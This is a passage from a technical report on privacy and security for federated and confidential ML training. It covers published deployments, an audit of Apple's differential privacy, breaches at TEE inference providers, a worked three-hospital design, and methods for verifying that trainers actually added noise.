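Apple has used federated learning to train models for Siri's speech recognition and its QuickType keyboard. In Apple Photos, it computed statistics to identify popular kinds of scenes. Meta's Papaya system trains models on phones and combines their updates inside Intel SGX enclaves. The phones don't wait for each other, so a slow phone doesn't delay a round.

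| Deployment | Model training or statistics | Main protections described |
|---|---|---|
| Gboard language models, 2022–2024 | Model training | DP, with secure aggregation for two models |
| Gboard word discovery, 2025 | Statistics | TEEs, public log, DP |
| Google Recorder, 2025 | Statistics, using a finished model | TEEs, public log, DP |
| Gboard language models, 2026 | Model training | TEEs, public log, DP |
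| Meta's Papaya | Model training | SGX enclaves for combining updates |
| Apple's device analytics | Statistics | DP, with secure aggregation for some data |

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing are also large deployments of confidential computing, but they run trained models to answer users' requests. They are evidence that companies can operate such systems at scale, but not that companies can train models in them.

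Hospitals and banks have published less about routine use. Daly, Xiao and colleagues cite a research competition on outlining tumors in medical scans as their hospital example and a fraud-detection system built with NVIDIA FLARE as their bank example. MLex's *Singapore launches new privacy-enhancing technology guides, expands PET Sandbox* (2026) reports new government-backed trials of TEEs with Singapore General Hospital and the payments company Ant International. A sandbox trial shows that an organization is interested in a system, but doesn't show that it relies on the system every day.

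### What Singapore's guide makes standard

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, released version 1.0.0 of its *Federated Learning Deployment Guide* in July 2026, according to *Credits and Version History* (2026). The guide accompanies one from the country's data protection commission and covers federations of known organizations. It includes working software built from Flower, PyTorch and the differential privacy library Opacus. GovTech tested this software in the government's commercial cloud.

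The security baseline in GovTech's *Reference Deployment at a Glance* includes mutual TLS, signed container images, restricted networks, minimal access rights and audit logs. The agency's example checks client certificates in a proxy in front of the coordinator, probably because Flower doesn't use them itself. The baseline doesn't include signatures on datasets or checkpoints.

GovTech Singapore's guide recommends differential privacy "where needed" and sets no maximum epsilon, so each project chooses whether to use it. A team that leaves it out should document why other controls are enough. Every team should record the remaining risk and who accepted it, whether or not it uses differential privacy. The guide groups enclave-based components with optional or advanced features.

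This order makes practical sense, given how much accuracy a small federation loses with DP. But the baseline alone does not protect against a curious coordinator or leaks from the finished model, so the written justification is the most important part of the guide's advice on DP, and also the easiest to treat as a formality.

### Apple's differential privacy

Apple announced in 2016 that it would use DP when collecting data from customers' devices, with each device adding noise before sending anything. It didn't explain how it had chosen its privacy settings. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) investigated those settings through experiments and code analysis. 9to5Mac reported that the researchers found an epsilon of 6 on macOS and 14 on iOS 10. Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of DP, called a value of 14 per day "relatively pointless" as a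 safeguard.

The 2017 dispute was about whether Apple's settings were too weak. In *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework*, Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026) checked whether the software met its stated guarantees. They reverse-engineered the programs in two versions of macOS, ran Apple's own noise-adding code and tested its output. Five of the nine mechanisms they examined violated DP. Those five covered 87% of the data collection in macOS Sonoma and 68% in the later Sequoia.

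Many of the violations came from how computers store decimal numbers. Suppose a program can add noise only in multiples of 0.5. If the true value is 2.0, the result always ends in .0 or .5, and if it is 2.1, the result ends in .1 or .6. The last digit reveals which of the two is the true value, however large the noise is. Real programs have much smaller gaps between possible noise values, but attackers can exploit them in a similar way. Chourasia and colleagues found this weakness in every Apple mechanism that used this type of noise.

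The audit is also the source of the report, cited by Ge and colleagues, that one component of Apple's system ran with DP turned off. More specifically, the audit found that some configurations using secure aggregation had on-device noise disabled, so anyone with access to the device's logs could see records from before the aggregation. Secure aggregation of this type splits each record between servers, which can read it only if they collude. The data was therefore not simply open to Apple, but it lacked a protection that Apple had advertised.

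Chourasia and colleagues found iPhone logs that had leaked onto the public internet and decoded them to recover websites visited in Safari and information about emoji use. This did not involve training a model, but a federation that adds noise on each participant's machine could make the same mistakes with its noise generator, settings or logs.

### TEEs in developer mode

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a November 2026 breach at Phala, which sells access to AI models that run only in TEEs. The security researcher HD Moore had planted fake secrets in requests to AI providers to see whether anyone would use them. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE, and the attacker had got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the TEE's protection.

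At NEAR AI, another provider, the TEE was working, but the software inside it had an administrative route with no password. An attacker reached the route through a flaw in the company's proxy and ran malicious code. Attestation couldn't have prevented this, because the vulnerable software had itself been approved.

The NEAR AI case also shows that public inspection can miss exploitable flaws. The software was open to outside reviewers, and one company had reviewed dozens of versions since July. In August, the company pointed out the missing password but missed both flaws that the attacker combined. Miller describes another weakness, in a third provider's encryption, that four volunteer reviews, including his own, had missed. Google's public log likewise helps only if someone competent reads the programs it lists.

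### What organizations choose to disclose

Nearly all the figures for Gboard come from Google employees. The figures are detailed and consistent, and Google has published its privacy calculations, but it also chose which results to release. The 2024 epsilons are for models that Google launched, so any small-language model that DP made too inaccurate to use would be missing. The published results of the 2026 live test are likewise for the best of the TEE-trained versions, in one language.

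The Apple audit was possible because the relevant code runs on computers that customers own. Outsiders cannot inspect a company's servers in the same way, so mistakes there are less likely to become public. The audit is therefore not evidence that Apple's software is worse than that of companies whose systems nobody has examined.

Published accounts also cover DP and TEEs more than mutual TLS and file signatures, because DP and TEEs make good research papers and the other two are routine engineering. Companies have little reason to announce that they use these routine measures well, and a strong reason not to disclose that they neglect them.

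*Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) examines a proposal for a public list of DP deployments. Each entry would state whom or what the guarantee protects, the values of epsilon and delta, how the organization prepared its data, and how it tuned its settings. This would make it much easier to see that one company's epsilon covers a week of typing while another's covers a single upload. But the entries would rely on organizations' own descriptions of their software, and Apple's case shows that the software can behave differently.

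## How the four defenses fit together in one deployment

Google's Gboard system comes closest to combining all four defenses, but one company runs it for millions of phones. A federation of hospitals has only a few members, who know each other and can divide control among themselves.

Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to adapt a public image model to their own scans. They have 10,000, 10,000 and 20,000 patients respectively, with one scan per patient. The 400 records in the earlier example would be too few for useful training with differential privacy (DP). The hospitals train only the model's last layer, which has 10,000 weights, for 100 rounds. The coordinator runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), here a confidential virtual machine (VM) on a rented server. Hospital A runs the certificate authority, B builds the software, and C keeps the list of approved measurements.

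### Before training starts

Each hospital's training machine creates its own private key and sends a certificate request to A. A's administrator phones the hospital to compare a hash of the request, then signs the request. B and C check the fingerprint of the authority's root certificate through a separate channel. The coordinator gets its certificate later, because its private key should exist only inside the TEE, which isn't running yet.

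B builds two container images, one for the coordinator and one for training at the hospitals, and signs both. A and C build the same images from the source code, compare the hashes and add their own signatures. The hospitals' machines start an image only if all three have signed it.

Guo and colleagues describe how to link a signed image to attestation. In a confidential container, a policy lists the hash of every layer of the image and the commands, privileges and settings it may use. The hardware includes a measurement of this policy in the attestation report, and the software that starts containers blocks anything the policy doesn't list. C calculates the expected measurements, and A and B check them.

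When the VM starts, it creates a TLS private key and sends A a certificate request with an attestation report. A's administrator checks the report against C's list and signs the request. Each hospital then connects, checks the new certificate and asks for a fresh report tied to that connection. The hospital also checks that the firmware is recent, that debugging is off and that the processor is on the cloud provider's list of its own machines.

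In Guo and colleagues' 2024 design, each machine instead puts its attestation report in a certificate that it signs itself. A federation shouldn't copy that part today, because leaving out the certificate authority makes the diversion attack possible.

The last preparation is to release the key that encrypts checkpoints on the provider's disk. No hospital should be able to release it alone, so each holds one share. In a toy version, the shares are 12, 45 and 70, and the key is the last two digits of their sum, 27. A hospital sends its share only after its own attestation check succeeds. If A's administrator wrongly approves a tampered machine, that machine receives only A's share, 12, and every key from 0 to 99 is still possible. But one absent hospital can block a restart. More elaborate schemes can recover the key from any two of the three shares.

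### During each round and at release

The training program at each hospital first checks the signature on the current model. It then computes a gradient for every scan, clips it to a length of 2.5 and adds up the results. It adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 to each of the 10,000 numbers in the sum. After 100 rounds, each record has an epsilon of about 2.8 at a delta of 0.000001.

The three hospitals' noise combines to about 87 per weight, or 0.0022 after dividing by 40,000 patients. Across all 10,000 weights, the noise vector is about 0.22 long. The average clipped gradient is at most 2.5 long and usually much shorter, so the model can learn broad patterns but probably not subtle ones.

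Nobody outside a hospital checks that it added the differential privacy noise. If hospital A left the noise out, the model would be slightly more accurate, and only A's patients would bear the risk. Hospitals B and C would have only indirect evidence of the omission, such as updates from A that vary too little from round to round.

Each hospital also commits to its dataset before the first round. Its software hashes each block of the disk, then hashes pairs of hashes until one number remains. The hospital mixes that number with a random value and publishes the result, which reveals nothing about the scans. In Guo and colleagues' system, the hospitals also train in TEEs, which reject data that doesn't match the commitment. A dishonest hospital can still commit to bad data, but it can't change that data after seeing how the model develops. In an early test with small images, the TEEs and the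 data checks together reduced throughput by 5%.

Using TEEs at both ends creates a circular dependency. The coordinator's policy has to list the hospitals' measurements, and the hospitals' policy has to list the coordinator's. If each measurement covers the policy, calculating either one requires already having the other. Guo and colleagues leave the hospitals' policy out of the hospitals' measurement, which removes the circular dependency and still lets the hospitals inspect the coordinator's policy.

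Each hospital sends its noisy sum over mutual TLS. The coordinator checks the certificate, compares the name in it with the name on the update, and rejects a second update for the same round. It also rejects updates whose length exceeds a limit. The sum of A's clipped gradients has a length of at most 25,000, and its noise is about 5,000 long, so a limit of 31,000 would almost never exclude an honest update from A. The coordinator adds the three sums, divides by 40,000 and updates the model.

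The coordinator then signs the checkpoint with another key that exists only inside the TEE. The signed provenance record lists the hashes of the container image, the configuration, the previous checkpoint, the three updates and the three dataset commitments. Before the next round, each hospital confirms that its own update is listed and compares its checkpoint's hash with those of the other two hospitals to make sure all three have the same model.

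After the last round, the hospitals test the model on patients who weren't in the training data. Two of the three hospitals must sign the final version before outsiders can use it. The hospitals publish the epsilon and delta and explain that the differential privacy guarantee covers one record. Once the weights are public, neither mutual TLS nor the TEE protects the patients any further.

### Removing one defense at a time

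| Missing defense | Who gains | What they can do | What still limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS | Eavesdropper, impostor | Copy updates and the model, or send updates as hospital B | The noise limits what updates reveal about a patient |
| Signed artifacts | Supplier of tampered files | Run code next to the raw scans at all three hospitals | Attestation, but only at the coordinator |
| TEE | Cloud operator, coordinator's owner | Read each hospital's update, copy the model or change the result | The hospitals' own noise, for privacy only |
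| Differential privacy | Person who queries the model, or two hospitals that collude | Look for traces of single patients, or work out the third hospital's exact update | Nothing in the other three defenses |

Losing signatures would do the most damage here, although they are the easiest of the four defenses to add, because the training image runs inside the hospitals and can read every scan before clipping or noise is applied. A firewall that lets the training machines contact only the coordinator would make it harder for a malicious image to send the scans out.

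If the coordinator kept TLS but stopped requiring client certificates, eavesdroppers still couldn't read the traffic, but anyone could submit updates. Attesting the coordinator wouldn't prevent this, because attestation only lets the hospitals verify the coordinator.

The TEE contributes less to privacy in this design than in Google's, because the updates already contain noise when they arrive. The hospitals accept a noisier model in return for depending less on the hardware.

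Allen and colleagues describe a simpler alternative, in which the hospitals upload their records to one TEE and train the model there. This avoids the network delays and lower accuracy of federated learning. But a single hardware flaw could expose every scan, and removing the TEE would be the worst loss in the table. According to Allen and colleagues, organizations today instead pool data in ordinary clouds that comply with US health privacy law, and they rely on access controls, encryption and contracts.

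### Shared points of failure

The removal table applies only if the defenses fail separately. They can fail together if one administrator runs the certificate authority, signs the container images and maintains the list of measurements. An attacker who takes over the administrator's computer can sign a malicious image, add its measurement to the list and issue a certificate in the coordinator's name. All the hospitals' checks then succeed. The malicious image can also leave out the noise, so all four defenses fail.

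This is why A, B and C divide those jobs and rebuild each other's software. The division adds little protection if all three administrators log in through the same account provider, or if one contractor manages their computers.

TLS keys, attestation challenges and DP noise all depend on random-number generators. A flaw like the one in AMD's Zen 5 processors could make several of them guessable on the same machine. An attacker who could guess both a hospital's TLS secrets and its noise might decrypt an update and subtract the noise.

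The coordinator's TEE also holds two keys, one for TLS and one for signing checkpoints. A bug that leaks its memory could expose both, and an attacker who obtained them could impersonate the coordinator and send the hospitals any model with a valid signature. The hospitals could reduce this risk by requiring a second signature from a separate machine that repeats the aggregation, but that machine would need its own TEE to receive the updates.

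### Checking that a trainer really added noise

Local training is the unchecked step in the example, and testing the finished model can't replace that check. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that a training program can pass every test of this kind and still have no DP guarantee. It constructs a program with a hidden trigger that makes the program output the training data. Attacks also give only a lower bound on how much a model leaks. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites an audit that measured an epsilon of 1.6 for a model with a theoretical limit of 8. The audit didn't establish whether the true value was closer to 1.6 or 8.

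Ge and colleagues check the training itself. They consider a company that wants to prove to a regulator that it used DP-SGD. Running the whole job in a CPU TEE would provide the proof, but on their language tasks it took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as training on a GPU. Their system therefore computes the gradients on an ordinary GPU. The TEE keeps the official copy of the model, generates the noise and checks some of the GPU's work.

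Generating the noise in the TEE isn't enough, because the company can forge the gradients. It can secretly train a second model without DP and submit gradients that pull the official model toward it. If the official weights are (1, 1) and the secret ones are (0.5, 1.2), the company submits a multiple of the difference, (0.5, −0.2). Training subtracts the gradient, so the official weights move toward the secret ones.

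To catch this, the TEE waits for the GPU to submit its clipped, averaged gradient for each step, then recomputes the gradient itself with 10% probability. A company that cheats in *M* steps therefore escapes detection with probability 0.9<sup>M</sup>, which is 59% for 5 steps, 35% for 10 and 0.5% for 50. The TEE reveals the noise for a step only after the GPU has submitted its gradient, so the company can't choose a gradient that cancels the noise.

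An exact comparison would reject honest runs, because GPUs and CPUs round numbers differently. The TEE therefore has to allow small differences, which a dishonest company could use to push the model slightly at every step. To limit this, the TEE keeps a running total of the differences it finds and stops the run if the total exceeds a budget. With the language models, a company has at most a 5% chance of passing the checks with small pushes that add up to more than 5.5 to 9.5 times the clipping limit.

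The TEE runs its checks in the background while training continues, and it issues a certificate only if they all succeed. When the TEE checked 10% of the steps, fine-tuning GPT-2 and RoBERTa models took 4.4 to 14.9% longer than the same DP training without checks. Checking 15% of the steps raised the maximum slowdown to 30.2%. Ge and colleagues tested only one GPU and estimated the time for training inside the TEE from five steps.

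### What the certificate does not prove

The system reliably catches only repeated cheating. For cheating in fewer than 50 steps, Ge and colleagues rely on experiments in which the company gained little from it. At an epsilon of 2, forging 50 steps improved the results by less than one point on five of six tasks and by about 2.3 points on the sixth. They also found no measurable increase in what two membership inference attacks revealed.

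The benefit of forging steps can be much larger at a larger epsilon. On CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8, forging 120 steps raised accuracy from 72% to 85%, and training without DP reached 92%. Checks on this image model were also slower, so the team checked only 2% or 5% of the steps. At 2%, forging 120 steps would go unnoticed about 9% of the time. Checking 2% of the steps made training 13% slower, and checking 5% made it 31% slower.

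The worst case for privacy is far more serious than the experiments suggest. With *N* records and *M* forged steps out of *T*, Ge and colleagues estimate that epsilon grows by a factor of

√(1 + (*M*/*T*)(4*N*² − 1))

In honest training, one record moves the average gradient by at most *C*/*N*. A forged gradient can depend entirely on one patient's record and change by 2*C*. With 10,000 records and forgeries in 0.5% of the steps, the formula multiplies epsilon by about 1,400. Ge and colleagues reply that a company seeking a better model has no reason to spend its forgeries on one person. That argument is sensible, but it relies on the company's incentives, so the certificate doesn't prove the stated epsilon against a trainer who wants to leak a particular record.

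The certificate also leaves the choice of data to the trainer. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) raises this problem for proofs of DP training in general and suggests that trusted, independent parties sign the records. For example, a hospital could enter the same patient 50 times, and DP-SGD would clip and protect each copy as a separate record. If each record needed a valid signature from a different patient, the proof would expose the copies.

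In the hospital example, each hospital could run the checker beside its own GPU and send the certificate to the other two. The GPU needs no secrecy because it never leaves the hospital. If only the model's last layer needs training, though, running the whole job in a CPU TEE is simpler and probably fast enough, since training 10,000 weights takes so little computation that even a ninefold slowdown hardly matters. Ge and colleagues' method is more useful when a hospital fine-tunes a larger part of the model.

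### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation followed certain rules without revealing its data. In Shamsabadi and colleagues' system, a model's owner proves to an auditor that it sampled the records, clipped the gradients and added the noise as DP-SGD requires.

Neither the owner nor the auditor can be allowed to choose the random seed alone. The owner might try many seeds and keep the one that gives the most accurate model, while an auditor who knew the seed could subtract the noise. The owner therefore commits to a secret number first, and the auditor then sends another. The seed has a 1 wherever the binary digits of the two numbers differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The owner can't predict the seed when committing because the auditor's number comes later, and the auditor can't work it out because the owner's number stays secret.

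*Confidential-DPproof* reports 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a certified epsilon of 0.55, after a run of about 100 hours. Shamsabadi and colleagues admit that their privacy accounting doesn't fully match the way the program shuffles records into batches. The proof can therefore be correct while the epsilon it certifies is somewhat too low.

*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves every training step separately and folds the proofs into one. In the federated learning version, each participant proves that its update follows the rules, and the coordinator checks the proof before adding the update to the total. A proof is 3 to 4 KB and takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to check, however long the training lasted.

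Creating these proofs is the slow part. Ge and colleagues write that the overhead can exceed a thousandfold even for models with 10 million weights. The delay depends heavily on the task, and researchers are reducing it quickly. *VDDP* (2025) reports creating proofs 50 to about 4 million times faster than an earlier scheme, but this result is for private data analysis in general, not neural network training.

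The problem may be avoidable for simple models. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* presents a method for convex problems, in which training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Checking the privacy guarantee takes only one gradient per record, which is less computation than the fastest known training method needs. Training a last layer is often a convex problem, so the hospitals might be able to use this method, but they would have to replace DP-SGD with the paper's algorithm.

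### Using a TEE for integrity without secrecy

Attested TLS has a weakness when participants run TEEs on their own premises. After the handshake, the coordinator treats everything on the connection as coming from the approved program. But hospital A's administrator controls the machine. If the administrator extracts the connection's key through a side channel, hospital A can send any update and it will appear to come from the TEE.

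*ExclaveFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a TEE, called an exclave, that doesn't depend on keeping secrets in its memory. An exclave guarantees that nobody altered a computation but doesn't hide the data. Its only secret, the key that signs attestation reports, stays inside a separate security processor.

ExclaveFL runs each task (training, adding noise, combining the updates and producing the new model) in its own exclave. After every task, the hardware signs a report containing the hashes of the program, its inputs and its outputs. The participant adds its own signature and publishes the resulting statement in an append-only log. An auditor then joins the statements into a graph that links each task's output to the task that used it.

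Suppose A's training task produces an update with the hash 7b…, and its noise task turns that into c9…. The combining task should list c9… among its inputs. If it lists 7b…, A skipped the noise. If it lists d2…, which no approved task produced, someone changed the update in transit. Using a different dataset or program would also change a hash in the graph. The auditor can detect cheating without seeing any scans, but only after the task has run.

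Guo and colleagues tested the design with four participants training for ten rounds. Protection reduced throughput by 9% for GPT-2, BERT and the image model VGG9. The same models lost 3 to 4% in ordinary confidential VMs that attested only once. LeNet, a tiny image model, lost 29% because its training is so short that fixed delays take up a larger share of the total time. Hashing is the slowest part of each report, taking 675 milliseconds per gigabyte, compared with 22 milliseconds to create and sign the report.

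The federated learning framework, NVIDIA FLARE, runs outside the exclaves, so nobody has to trust it. Guo and colleagues list three critical flaws found in FLARE and say none would have affected the tasks inside the exclaves. An attacker could still use such a flaw to drop or reorder messages, but the graph would show the gaps.

Hardware for exclaves doesn't exist yet, so the prototype runs on AMD's SEV-SNP. There, a VM requests attestation reports using keys in its own memory, and an attacker who stole those keys could obtain false reports. Guo and colleagues propose firmware changes to remove the dependence on these keys. Their measurements therefore show how much overhead the approach might add, but not that it is secure.

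They also argued in 2024 that attacks on a TEE's integrity are rarer than side channels. Fabricked and Mior, both disclosed in 2026, weaken that argument because they let an operator forge SEV-SNP reports. A dishonest hospital that forged these reports could give the auditor a complete but entirely false graph.

Exclaves do not keep any data confidential, so hospitals would still need noise or secure aggregation to protect their updates. Exclaves therefore suit a design like the one above, in which each hospital adds its own noise.

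### When one defense gets in the way of another

Noise makes a dishonest hospital harder to detect. In the example, A's noise vector is about 5,000 long, and its length varies by about 35 from round to round. If A adds a push of 500 in a direction of its choice, the length typically rises by only about 25. The coordinator couldn't detect the push from the length, yet it is as large as the most that 200 patients could contribute together.

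A constant push is easier to detect in an average over many rounds. After 100 rounds, the noise in A's average update has a length of only about 500, while a constant push still has a length of 500. But the average also contains A's honest gradient, and a hospital with unusual patients would push in a constant direction too, so staff would have to investigate before excluding any hospital.

Secure aggregation would rule out this kind of monitoring altogether, so a TEE is the better partner for it.

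The problem is worse when each person adds noise to a single answer. Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues explain in *Vεrity* (2025) that dishonest users can then distort the total much more than they could without noise. Suppose each person in a survey gives a true yes-or-no answer 60% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. To correct for the noise, the analyst counts each yes as 3 and each no as −2. A dishonest person who always answers yes therefore adds 3 to the estimated total, while an honest person whose true answer is yes adds 1 on average. *Vεrity* proposes two protocols to prevent this kind of poisoning.

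DP also conflicts with the best check on provenance, which is to repeat the training and compare the results. Repeating it exactly requires the noise generator's seed, but anyone who has the seed can remove the noise. The hospitals could repeat a run on synthetic scans with a public seed, which would test the software without exposing patients. To verify the real run, they need a TEE or a zero-knowledge proof.

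Confidential GPUs make performance problems harder to diagnose. Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's usual timing function could return negative times in confidential mode. Software that times several versions of a calculation to find the fastest may then choose a slow one. Asad and Grunseid instead used a different GPU clock or measured the whole job from outside. Their most detailed traces required the GPU's debug mode, which a hospital's attestation check should reject.

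Urgent updates conflict with careful review. Fixing a flaw in the coordinator's software changes its measurement, so the hospitals will refuse to connect until they have approved the new version. If they skip the independent rebuild to save time, one compromised engineer at B could get a malicious version approved. The hospitals should practice a fast rebuild and pause training if they can't finish one.

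### A smaller set for one company's cluster

A company that trains on its own machines, with its own staff and data, needs fewer defenses. It should first fix the weaknesses that attackers already exploit, by keeping the cluster off the public internet and requiring credentials for job submission, dashboards and storage. Mutual TLS is a good way for services to authenticate each other. Gradient traffic can stay unencrypted on an isolated network, but if other teams or suppliers can reach that network, the company should encrypt the traffic with IPsec or in the network cards.

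Next, the company should ban checkpoint formats that can run code, record the hashes of outside packages, and sign its container images and checkpoints automatically. The programs that load these files must refuse unsigned ones. Someone other than the cluster's administrator should control the signing key. Signing takes seconds or minutes per checkpoint, so there is little reason to postpone it.

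Differential privacy (DP) is worth adding if the training data contains personal information and people outside the company will query the model. The company has to decide before training, because engineers can't add the guarantee to a finished model. If the data contains nothing about individuals, DP would make the model less accurate for little benefit.

For most companies that own their hardware, a TEE can come last. It becomes more important if the company rents GPUs from a provider it doesn't fully trust, or if a customer's contract requires protection from administrators. On a single server, training in a TEE took 11 to 24% longer in Asad and Grunseid's tests and 22 to 48% longer in Verma and Drean's. No published figures appear to cover larger clusters. A company that already signs its images and can rebuild them exactly will find a TEE easier to adopt, because it can calculate the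 measurements that attestation needs.
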